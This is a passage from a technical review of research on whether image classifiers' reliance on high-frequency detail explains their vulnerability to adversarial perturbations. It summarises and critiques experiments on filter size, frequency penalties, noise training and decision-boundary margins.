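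Practical networks use small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels. For these, Ortega Caro and colleagues appeal to the uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a small region can't also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies:

$$\|w\|_{S^c}+\|\hat w\|_{\Omega^c}\ \ge\ C(S,\Omega)\,\|w\|$$

Here w is a filter and ŵ is its Fourier transform. S is a short stretch of pixels, Ω is the set of low frequencies, and the superscript c means everything outside the set. C is a constant that depends only on S and Ω. If the filter fits inside S, the first term is zero, so at least a fixed share of the filter's strength lies at high frequencies. The Fourier transform of β is the product of the layers' transforms, so the proof extends this result to the whole network by bounding β's low-frequency part by the product of the layers' low-frequency parts. The paper's Theorem 1 states that smaller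 filters concentrate more of β's energy in high frequencies.

The proof does not fully establish the theorem. A short filter can't shut out high frequencies completely, but it can favour low ones. A blurring filter with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ has only about 8% of its energy in the upper half of the frequency range, and two in a row have under 2%. The last step is also doubtful, because lowering an upper bound on the low-frequency part does not necessarily shrink the part itself.

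Caro and colleagues offer stronger evidence in their experiments. They trained small networks on five datasets and measured the frequency below which half the energy of the adversarial perturbations lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this frequency was higher for small filters than for filters as wide as the image. Locally connected layers, which use small filters but don't share weights across positions, did not have the same effect, so both small size and weight sharing seem necessary for it. The pattern differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to a lack of useful high-frequency information in those images.

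They also hid a class-specific signal in a band of frequencies in every CIFAR-10 training and test image. The high-frequency signal was a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one. The table gives the accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers.

| Network | No signal | Medium-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters as wide as the image | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
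| Small filters, shared weights | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small filters, separate weights | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

All three networks scored 100% with the low-frequency signal, but only the ordinary small-filter network learned to use the high-frequency signal fully. Like b in the two-number example, the high-frequency signal is very faint but always right. This is good evidence that architecture affects which cues a network learns to use. However, the hidden signals are artificial, and photographs may contain no fine cue as reliable.

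On ImageNet, purely convolutional models again had the highest-frequency perturbations, Transformers had lower-frequency ones, and hybrids fell in between. But models with lower-frequency perturbations were not better protected. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for all 18 networks, including the Transformers and the networks without convolutions. Ortega Caro and colleagues wrote in the 2020 abstract that avoiding convolutions reduces the high-frequency bias "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks", a remark that is not in the 2024 abstract. Their theory therefore concerns where perturbations lie in the spectrum and does not explain why they exist.

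Even the link between the learned weights and the perturbations is weak. For linear networks, the group expected perturbations proportional to the learned weights β, but the rank correlation between the two spectra was only 0.24 to 0.35. They explain that an attack needs only a minimal change and may use just a few of the available features.

### Dataset dependence

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that adversarial examples don't belong to any fixed part of the frequency spectrum. They think researchers inferred that the perturbations were high-frequency because people can't see them, then tested this mostly on CIFAR-10. They found that low-frequency perturbations can also be invisible on larger images.

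Their main step is to measure how a network's largest output score changes with each pixel of the perturbation, then convert that gradient to frequencies with the discrete cosine transform. They treat the result as proportional to the perturbation's spectrum. This is reasonable for a single step that follows the gradient exactly, but only approximate for PGD under the maximum norm, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. They acknowledge that taking the sign moves some low-frequency information to higher frequencies.

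In ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, the gradients were concentrated at high frequencies and shifted to lower ones after adversarial training. In networks trained on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images, the gradients were concentrated at low and middle frequencies even before adversarial training. Maiya and colleagues found the same contrast when they used VGG-16 instead of ResNet-18 and when they used ℓ2 attacks. They also retrained on shrunken images from the two larger datasets, and they attribute the remaining differences to the data, not the image size.

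They then deleted frequencies at random from the training images and tested on unaltered images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of the bands lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

This directly challenges *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020), which holds that standard models are fragile because they rely more on high frequencies, while robust models rely on low ones. Maiya and colleagues repeated its measurement on the two larger datasets and found that the networks already favoured low frequencies before adversarial training, though they were still vulnerable.

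*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that adversarial perturbations depend on both the data and the model's own frequency bias. A model that relied more on low frequencies had lower-frequency perturbations than an ordinary model trained on the same images.

Maiya and colleagues show a difference between datasets but don't derive it. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, offer a derivation based on weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. In the simplest case, they assume a linear network with one layer, squared error as the loss, and image frequencies that vary independently of one another. The network's weight at frequency j is then

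$$\hat v_j\approx\frac{\tau_j}{\lambda+\tau_j}\,\hat v_j^{\,LS}$$

Here τ_j is the variance of the training images at that frequency, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and v̂_j^LS is the weight that best fits the labels without a penalty. If τ falls as 1/f² and λ equals the variance at 8 cycles per image, the weight at 2 cycles keeps 94% of its unpenalised value and the weight at 16 cycles keeps 20%. Weight decay therefore penalises the large weights that faint cues require.

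Godfrey and colleagues tested the prediction on nonlinear networks. Networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images were generally less sensitive to higher frequencies, while training on high-pass images raised sensitivity to frequencies above the filter's cutoff. In several network families, sensitivity matched the training images more closely in deeper networks and with stronger weight decay. The prediction could fail in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Most of the experiments on frequency reliance used ResNets, which have these connections.

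Their CIFAR-10 result also conflicts with that of Maiya and colleagues, who, like Krishnamachari and colleagues, found that ordinarily trained networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on that dataset. Residual connections can't fully explain the disagreement, because Maiya and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Differences in weight decay might explain it, but neither group tested its networks under the other's training settings.

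## Whether reliance goes with vulnerability across models and classes

If adversarial perturbations work through a classifier's use of fine detail, classifiers that rely more on fine detail should be easier to fool. Several groups have tested this by comparing existing classifiers. These comparisons can show whether reliance and vulnerability are correlated, but not whether one causes the other, because classifiers trained in different ways differ in many respects. The results also depend on how researchers measure reliance, and a common measure is derived from the attack itself.

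### Measuring reliance from the perturbation

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, compared 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of them from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Six were trained in the ordinary way, seven were adversarially trained, two were trained against corruptions such as noise, and two had a fixed filter in front of the network. For each classifier and each of 1,000 test images, they ran several attacks and kept the smallest change they found that produced a particular wrong answer.

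The half-power frequency of these perturbations is the frequency below which half of their power lies. Every robust classifier had a lower half-power frequency than the ordinary ones, and classifiers with lower half-power frequencies needed larger perturbations to fool them. Nine ImageNet classifiers showed the same relation, but only two of them had adversarial training, so those two may account for much of it.

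Both numbers in this comparison come from the same perturbations, and a classifier can be sensitive to a pattern that contributes nothing to its correct answers. A variation on the earlier two-number classifier shows the problem. The first input, a, is 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The second, d, stands for some fine detail and is zero in every ordinary image. The rule is sign(a + kd), where k is a fixed weight. The smallest change that flips the answer, and the share of its power that falls on d, are

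$$\|\tau\|_2=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

| Weight k | Accuracy lost by deleting d | Share of the perturbation's power in d | Smallest change that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 99% | 0.10 |

A plot of the last two columns would look like the one Li and colleagues report, with more fine detail in the perturbations of the more vulnerable classifiers. But none of these classifiers uses d to label an ordinary image. The correlation is therefore partly circular, and it can't show that using fine detail makes a classifier vulnerable. The match is even closer for the classifiers with a blur in front, because the blur weakens the high frequencies of any perturbation and so pushes the attacker towards lower ones.

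Other studies have the same problem. Shao and colleagues correlate changes in the perturbation spectrum with gains in robustness across networks trained to resemble the brain. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that 89% to 95% of the adversarial gradient's energy lies at middle and high frequencies in four versions of CLIP's image encoder, and treats this as a shared weakness of large pretrained encoders. That share is hard to interpret without a baseline, because most of the spectrum lies far from the centre. In a 224-pixel image, a gradient with equal energy at every frequency would have 90% of its energy beyond a radius of r = 40.

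### Similar spectra with different robustness

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* shows that the shape of a perturbation's spectrum can be a poor guide to a classifier's robustness. The study froze a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and trained a single linear layer to predict labels from its internal activations. It then compared the spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations for this classifier, an ordinary one and an adversarially trained one.

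On CIFAR-10, the perturbations for the diffusion-based classifier had less high-frequency content than those for the ordinary one and resembled those for the adversarially trained one. The diffusion-based classifier withstood small perturbations better than the ordinary one, but it was not as robust as the adversarially trained one, and the researchers conclude that it would still need adversarial training to be competitive. They also re-examined a classifier built on frozen diffusion features, which had been reported to keep 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. That classifier adds random noise to its input, and its accuracy fell to 17.3% when the attack accounted for the noise.

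The mismatch arises partly because the researchers scaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1. This lets them compare the spectra's shapes, but a classifier ten times as sensitive as another at every frequency would have the same scaled spectrum.

On ImageNet, the ordinary classifier was a Transformer, and its perturbations were less concentrated at high frequencies than those of the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. They still had more mid-frequency content than the perturbations of the other two ImageNet classifiers. The ImageNet diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, so an attack must also pass through the compression network. The researchers caution that this may affect the spectrum.

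The same paper also compares the size of the sensitivity, not only how it is spread across frequencies. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the researchers pushed a classifier's internal activations towards those of the diffusion model. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 63.35% to 64.09%. The classifier's gradient shrank overall, and it shrank most at low frequencies, where most of the sensitivity was. When they instead used a network trained to label noisy images as the target, accuracy under attack fell to 62.62%, and sensitivity to middle and high frequencies rose. The first result suggests that a classifier can become more robust mainly by becoming less sensitive to low frequencies, while the second fits a link between high-frequency sensitivity and vulnerability. Both changes in accuracy are less than one percentage point, so neither result is strong evidence.

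### Hybrid images

Li and colleagues also tested reliance without an attack. They combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another from a different class, and recorded which label the classifier preferred. As the boundary moves to higher frequencies, the hybrid contains more of the first image, and the classifier switches to that image's label. They call the boundary frequency at which both labels are equally likely the reversal frequency. A classifier with a low reversal frequency needs only the coarse part of an image to choose its label over a competing one.

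Hybrid images, like filtered images, are unfamiliar to a classifier, but they have no missing frequency band, so the test measures which band the classifier follows when two disagree. The robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, including the adversarially trained ones, had lower reversal frequencies than the ordinary ones. Between these groups, robustness to attack does go with a preference for low frequencies, and this finding isn't circular.

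It is less clear whether reliance and vulnerability go together across classifiers, because the researchers plotted reversal frequency against accuracy on corrupted images, not against robustness to attack. They report both reversal frequency and robustness to attack for only two pairs of networks. In each pair, one network was trained normally and the other was also trained to imitate recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in mice or monkeys. The table converts the networks' reversal frequencies to cycles per image.

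| Network | Smallest perturbation (average) | Half-power frequency of the perturbation | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, grey CIFAR-10 | 1.34/255 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| The same, with mouse data | 3.09/255 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| VGG-19, grey TinyImageNet | 1.93/255 | 20.2 | 13.6 |
| The same, with monkey data | 2.64/255 | 19.6 | 12.0 |

The network trained with mouse data changed more on every measure than the one trained with monkey data. The monkey-trained network's half-power frequency shifted by an amount well within the variation between images, yet the smallest perturbation that fooled it grew by more than a third. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 encodes other robust features that are not low-frequency. They estimate that neurons in mouse V1 prefer patterns of about 2.7 cycles per image, and those in monkey V1 about 16.3.

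The study therefore supports a link, but it can't show how strong the link is, because it has only two pairs of networks, and the pairs differ in architecture, dataset and species. The researchers themselves attribute only part of the robustness to a preference for low frequencies.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, made the largest comparison that measures frequency reliance independently of the attack. They argue that earlier studies mixed architectures, which affect both robustness and frequency reliance. They therefore compared 48 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet without extra data. The models differ only in how they were trained. The methods included adversarial training at various budgets, data augmentation, self-supervised learning and newer general-purpose recipes.

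To measure reliance, they applied low-pass and high-pass filters to the ImageNet test images at four cutoffs and divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on the unfiltered ones. The low-frequency score is the average of these ratios over the low-pass filters, and the high-frequency score is the average over the high-pass filters. The cutoffs range from 10% to 40% of the spectrum's width, so the low-pass filters keep frequencies up to about 11, 22, 33 and 44 cycles per image along each axis, or 1% to 15% of the coefficients. Each high-pass filter keeps the rest.

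The robustness test was a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual ImageNet budget, because networks without adversarial training have little resistance to stronger attacks. The stated step size is 2/255, four times the budget, so each step moves almost every pixel to the edge of its permitted range. Smaller steps might have found more errors.

The table shows eight of the 48 networks. The last column is the accuracy under attack divided by the accuracy on clean images.

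| Training | Low-frequency score | High-frequency score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 recipe | 0.63 | 0.01 | 76.2% | 18.4% | 24% |
| Newer TorchVision recipe | 0.66 | 0.01 | 80.3% | 39.9% | 50% |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 75.3% | 13.3% | 18% |
| AugMix | 0.74 | 0.02 | 77.5% | 31.0% | 40% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.84 | 0.09 | 75.8% | 40.4% | 53% |
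| PRIME (augmentation) | 0.71 | 0.13 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 40% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 72.0% | 66.4% | 92% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 54.5% | 52.6% | 96% |

Across all 48 networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found that a higher low-frequency score went with greater robustness to the attack. Among networks without adversarial training, the correlation was moderate, with a lot of scatter. The table shows how much robustness can differ between networks with similar scores. AugMix and adversarial training at 1/255 produce the same low-frequency score, but the AugMix network keeps 40% of its accuracy under attack and the adversarially trained one keeps 92%. The original and newer recipes give similar scores on both measures, but the network trained with the newer recipe keeps twice as large a share of its accuracy.

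The researchers report that some preference for low frequencies makes adversarially trained networks more robust, but too much makes them less robust. Most of that decline comes from how they measure robustness. They divide the frequency scores by clean accuracy but don't do the same for accuracy under attack, which can't exceed clean accuracy. As the perturbation budget used in training grows from 1/255 to 8/255, accuracy under attack falls by 14 points, but clean accuracy falls by 18. The attack therefore causes fewer additional mistakes, and the network keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy.

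The high-frequency score correlated negatively with robustness to attack, as claim 3 predicts. However, Gavrikov and Keuper reject this as a real connection, because networks with a score of just 0.01 ranged from 13% to 51% accuracy under attack. They do note that the most robust networks all had scores near zero.

The high-frequency score is also a crude measure. Even the highest-scoring network, PRIME, kept only 13% of its clean accuracy on high-pass images, although those images retained at least 85% of the coefficients. Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 did far better on severely high-pass filtered images after training on them. So a score near zero mostly shows that the network can't classify images without their low frequencies. It could still use fine detail when the rest of the image is present.

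Gavrikov and Keuper also repeated Subramanian and colleagues' noise test, modifying it to include more adversarially trained networks. The position of the noise-sensitive band in the spectrum did not correlate with robustness to attack. The band was wider in networks trained against larger attacks, spanning at least 7.4 octaves, compared with 5.7 for the original training recipe. A 224-pixel image spans only about seven octaves, so noise at almost any frequency affected these networks. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which robust networks ignore fine detail, though noise can disrupt a network even in a band that it doesn't use to recognise objects.

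Any correlation between high-frequency reliance and vulnerability that includes adversarially trained networks also has an alternative explanation. Adversarial training penalises faint cues, many of which are high-frequency, so it would lower high-frequency reliance and raise robustness even if the lower reliance contributed little to the gain. Gavrikov and Keuper say they can neither rule out nor prove a causal link with their set of models. Their adversarially trained networks shared all other training settings, which makes the group unusually uniform.

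Another approach that needs no attack is measuring the tuning of individual units. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* used striped patches at ten spatial frequencies, ten orientations and ten phases to find which frequency each unit preferred. The preferences in robust networks were closer to those of neurons in monkey V1, which Li and colleagues summarise as a smaller share of units tuned to high frequencies. This method is not circular, but a unit's preferred frequency doesn't show how much the unit contributes to the label.

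### Classes with frequency shortcuts

Comparing classes within a single network removes differences in architecture and training. Wang and colleagues at Twente did this in their 2025 search of ImageNet, which counted a class as having a shortcut if a network recognised enough of its images from about 5% of the spectrum. They attacked the ImageNet validation images with FGSM at 4/255 and averaged the results separately for classes with and without shortcuts. In all four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-b and CCT), the shortcut classes did better under attack, especially those with strong shortcuts. Two further runs of the search gave the same pattern. CCT, which had the most shortcut classes, was also the most robust of the four networks.

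We would expect the opposite if relying on a few frequencies made a classifier fragile. The researchers argue that adversarial noise hardly alters textures, so a network that relies on them can be "inherently robust" to it. This fits the earlier point that a cue stronger than the attack's budget survives. But an attacker can also leave the texture alone and add faint evidence for a different class, which their explanation leaves out.

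The result is weaker than it looks because a network can resist FGSM's single step and still fail against a longer search. Li and colleagues consider FGSM too weak for evaluating robustness because it gives only a loose upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would fool the network.

The shortcut classes also did better on clean images. If a network recognises 90% of images in the shortcut classes and 70% in the others, an attack that spoils half of the correct answers in each group leaves the shortcut classes at 45% and the others at 35%, although it was equally damaging to both. The share of correct answers that survive would be a fairer measure, but it may still favour easy classes, since a network tends to be more confident about them and changing its answer takes a larger perturbation. A better test would match the two groups on clean accuracy and confidence, then run a many-step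 attack.

The finding for strong shortcuts also depends on very few classes. At a threshold of 80% of images recognised, ResNet-18 has three such classes, ResNet-50 and ViT-b have one each, and CCT has 15. Each class has 50 validation images, so the average for ResNet-50 comes from 50 images.

CCT's lead over ResNet-50 under attack, like its lead on corrupted images, may come from something other than shortcuts. Among Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, changing only the training recipe doubled ResNet-50's accuracy under a small attack. CCT's lead is also weak evidence about high frequencies in particular, because shortcuts can occur at any frequency.

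## Changing a classifier's frequency reliance and measuring its robustness

Claim 3 is that adversarial perturbations work through a classifier's use of fine detail. A direct way to test it is to reduce that use and attack the classifier again. If the claim is right, the less the classifier relies on fine detail, the harder it should be to fool. Researchers have changed this reliance by editing a trained network's weights, adding a penalty during training, and altering the training images.

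### Smoothing the first layer

A convolutional filter, or kernel, responds weakly to high frequencies if its neighbouring weights are similar. Wang and colleagues compared pictures of the first-layer kernels in two ResNet-18 networks and found that the kernels were smoother in the adversarially trained network. They looked only at the first layer, because later layers don't receive the image itself.

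They then smoothed the kernels of both finished networks, without retraining, by adding to each weight a share ρ of its eight neighbours:

$$w'_{i,j}=w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal N(i,j)}w_{h,k}$$

At the edge of the kernel, copies of the edge weights replace the missing neighbours. With ρ = 1, a 3 by 3 checkerboard of +1 and −1 with +1 in the corners becomes a uniform kernel. Smoothing the kernel has nearly the same effect as blurring the image and leaving the network unchanged, since the order of two convolutions doesn't matter.

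The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The budgets of 0.03 and 0.09 are about 8/255 and 23/255.

| Network | ρ | Clean | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 85.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 74.3% | 16.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary | 1 | 63.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 0 | 70.7% | 43.5% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
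| Adversarially trained | 1 | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 22.5 points and raised its accuracy under PGD at the smaller budget by 8.3 points. Even so, its best accuracy under PGD is below the 10% that a network would score by giving every image the same label. That accuracy also barely changed when the budget tripled, which may mean that the attack stalled. Wang and colleagues point out that at a budget of 0.09 the smoothed ordinary network beats the unsmoothed adversarially trained one, but under PGD their accuracies are only 7.8% and 3.8%.

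The experiment also changes more than frequency reliance. At ρ = 1 the rule multiplies a uniform kernel by nine, so the later layers receive much larger values than they received in training, which may explain some of the lost clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels but that smooth kernels do not always make a network robust.

### Penalising high-frequency sensitivity

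Krishnamachari and colleagues note that later layers can, in principle, undo a change to the first layer's kernels. They therefore put the constraint on the whole network, through the gradient of its loss with respect to the image. If P_k is the share of the gradient's power at radius k in the spectrum, the training loss for a network steered towards low frequencies is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$$

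where N is the image width and λ, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the penalty. For a CIFAR-10 image, it discourages sensitivity to anything above about 5 cycles per image. Other versions steer the network towards middle or high frequencies, or towards an even spread. The training images stay whole, so the method avoids teaching the network on unfamiliar pictures.

The penalty clearly changed what the networks needed. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 test images after low-pass filtering.

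| Training | Unfiltered | r = 11 | r = 7 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Low-frequency penalty | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |

At r = 5, a filtered image keeps 81 of its 1,024 coefficients per channel, and the penalised network still labelled 78.3% of these filtered images correctly. It relied on low frequencies at least as much as the adversarially trained network did, and it lost less accuracy on clean images.

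That makes it a good candidate for testing claim 3, but Krishnamachari and colleagues do not report its accuracy under attack. They report only that PGD perturbations against each penalised network concentrated in the band the penalty had steered it towards, as expected when the penalty and the attack use the same gradient. This shows that steering a network moves the attack to another band, but it does not show whether the attack then needs a larger budget.

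Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, did run the attacks. Their penalty also acts on the gradient's spectrum. For one row or column of the spectrum, with magnitudes M_1 (lowest frequency) to M_l (highest), it rewards a large value of

$$\log B=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\alpha_i\log M_i$$

The weights α fall evenly from 1 to −1, so low frequencies raise B and high frequencies lower it. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The PGD attack took 50 steps from each of 10 starting points.

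| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with the penalty | 93.1% | 15.9% | 0% |
| On FGSM images | 84.8% | 85.1% | 0.01% |
| On FGSM images, with the penalty | 79.9% | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| On FGSM images, with GradAlign | 80.1% | 54.3% | 47.0% |
| On PGD images | 79.3% | 54.0% | 49.6% |

The second row tests claim 3 most cleanly, and the penalty made no difference there. The test is mild because the penalty was weak. Chan and colleagues tried stronger penalties, which moved sensitivity further towards low frequencies but made the networks worse overall.

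The jump from 0.01% to 46.3% may be weaker support for the claim than it appears, because the frequency penalty may have worked by preventing a known failure of FGSM training. The network trained on FGSM images scored slightly higher on attacked images than on clean ones, a sign that it had learned to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust. GradAlign, a known remedy for this failure, did just as well as the frequency penalty. It keeps the gradient pointing the same way at neighbouring inputs and has no term for frequency.

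It was less reliable at this on SVHN, where it reached 19.6% with a standard deviation of 16.3 points, against 46.6% for GradAlign. Chan and colleagues infer from the need for FGSM images that strong adversarial examples are more than high-frequency noise. They also reversed the penalty to push the FGSM-trained network towards high frequencies, and report that this weakened it against PGD, though its accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 was already close to zero.

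Both penalties limit how a classifier's sensitivity is divided among frequencies, but not its total. Suppose the gradient has a power of 1 at low frequencies and 9 at high ones. Training can reduce the high-frequency share from 90% to 10% by cutting the high-frequency power to 1/9 or by raising the low-frequency power to 81. The damage from a small perturbation of fixed ℓ2 size grows with the square root of the total power, which goes from 3.2 to 1.05 in the first case and to 9.5 in the second. Only the first change makes the network harder to attack, though both satisfy the penalty.

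### Noise, fog and contrast

Adding noise to the training images is a simpler way to discourage a network from using fine detail, because noise drowns out the faint high frequencies first. Yin and colleagues compared this method with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They added one wave at a time to the test images, always at the same total strength, and recorded each network's error rate. Training on noisy or attacked images removed most of the errors an ordinarily trained network made when the wave had a higher frequency, but added some at the lowest frequencies.

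They then tested the networks on 15 corruptions at five levels of severity each. The table also includes networks with a fixed filter in front and a network trained with AutoAugment. The researchers removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the 15 corruptions include them.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Shot noise | Glass blur | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
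| Ordinary | 96.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Low-pass filter, B = 15 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| High-pass filter, B = 31 | 93.8% | 88.1% | 78.1% | 53.7% | 47.4% | 67.5% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 86.1% |

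Fog and contrast changes alter mainly the low frequencies, while noise and blur alter more of the high ones. Yin and colleagues therefore explain the pattern as a trade-off in which networks that rely on low frequencies withstand damage to the high ones but lose accuracy when the low ones change. The network trained on noise lost 18 points in fog and 25 on contrast.

The trade-off isn't fixed, since AutoAugment improved robustness to both kinds of corruption at once. Frequency also doesn't fully explain robustness, because two disturbances with the same spectrum can affect a network very differently. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise whose strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suspect that a network can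 learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs hold most of their information at low frequencies.

Results from the other two groups also suggest that a preference for low frequencies need not reduce accuracy much in fog. On photographs from 25 ImageNet classes, at the second of five levels of severity, Krishnamachari and colleagues' ordinary network scored 44.6% in fog, their adversarially trained network 13.7%, and their network with the stronger low-frequency penalty (λ = 1) 46.7%. When the corruption was altered contrast instead of fog, the three scored 40.9%, 18.5% and 46.6%. So adversarial training must have changed something besides the balance of frequencies.

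When Chan and colleagues added their penalty to FGSM training, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 56.6% on images with fog and from 44.1% to 42.0% on images with altered contrast. Clean accuracy also fell by 4.9 points, which could account for most of the loss on fog and all of the loss on contrast.

A network can also resist noise in a frequency band while still relying on that band. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a network with the same maximum noise level that Yin and colleagues used, then removed the high frequencies from its test images. At r = 5 it scored 19.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 18.6%. Noise training had made it more tolerant of high-frequency disturbance, but it still depended on high-frequency detail. Yin and colleagues tested their networks on corruptions and did not attack the noise-trained one, so their comparison doesn't show whether a noise-trained network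 with a similar sensitivity map would also resist PGD.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured vulnerability separately in each frequency band. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface between images that get one label and images that get another. For a set S of permitted changes, such as all changes within one band, the margin of an image x is the length of the smallest change in S that alters its label:

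$$m_S(x)=\min_{\delta\in S}\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x)$$

F(x) is the label the classifier gives x. To find these changes, the group used DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and confined it to one band of the discrete cosine transform at a time.

They first checked what a small margin means, using artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which predicted the label. The network's median margin was 2.5 along that dimension and 12.4 when a change to the input could use any of the other 99. A network thus places its boundary close to the data in directions that help it tell the classes apart, and is fairly insensitive to changes in other directions.

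For networks trained on ImageNet and on handwritten digits, the margin was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For CIFAR-10, it was much more even across frequencies. To find out whether these patterns came from the images or the architecture, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained again. On ImageNet and the digits, the small margins moved with the data, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one.

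The researchers then kept only a 16 by 16 block of the lowest-frequency coefficients in each CIFAR-10 training image, a quarter of the total, which removes everything above about 8 cycles per image along either axis. A DenseNet-121 trained on these images became nearly insensitive to changes at higher frequencies, and its test accuracy was 89.7%. A network already trained on unfiltered images became similarly insensitive after a few more passes through the filtered ones, and scored 90.8%.

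This supports a limited version of claim 3. The ordinary network was vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations because its training images had useful detail at those frequencies, and removing that detail moved the decision boundary farther away in those directions. But an attacker who can use any frequency will choose the smallest perturbation that works, so the overall margin can be no larger than the smallest margin in any band. Increasing the margin at high frequencies helps only until the margin at low frequencies becomes the smaller one, and Zhang and colleagues' network trained on low-pass photographs still failed against a low-frequency attack.

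Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. Adversarial training increased the margin most at high frequencies, where the ordinary network's margin was already much larger than the perturbations used in training. They argue that slightly shifting the training images in some directions can make a network insensitive in others. If so, robust ImageNet networks' insensitivity to fine detail may be largely a side effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary network was weakest at low frequencies.

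### Networks trained to resemble the visual cortex

Shao and colleagues designed their study to separate frequency reliance from robustness. They started with networks that earlier work had made more robust through neural guidance, which trains the layer before the output to also match the responses of one area of the human visual cortex to photographs. Each of the seven networks was guided by a different area, from V1 to the late temporal-occipital area (TO), and robustness increased with later areas. The four comparison networks had no guidance, random targets, or real brain responses paired with the wrong images.

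The group measured robustness by attacking each network with PGD at several budgets and taking the area under the accuracy-versus-budget curve. They measured reliance as the share of the perturbations' power in each frequency band, which introduces circularity because both measures depend on adversarial perturbations. They then calculated how much each measure changed from the unguided network to each of the other ten, and correlated the two sets of changes.

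| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

In Subramanian and colleagues' noise experiment, people relied most on the band from 28 to 56 cycles. Taken alone, the correlations suggest that a network becomes robust by using the frequencies people use, or the very lowest ones, and neglecting the highest. The pattern was much the same with other attack budgets, with an ℓ2 attack and with FGSM.

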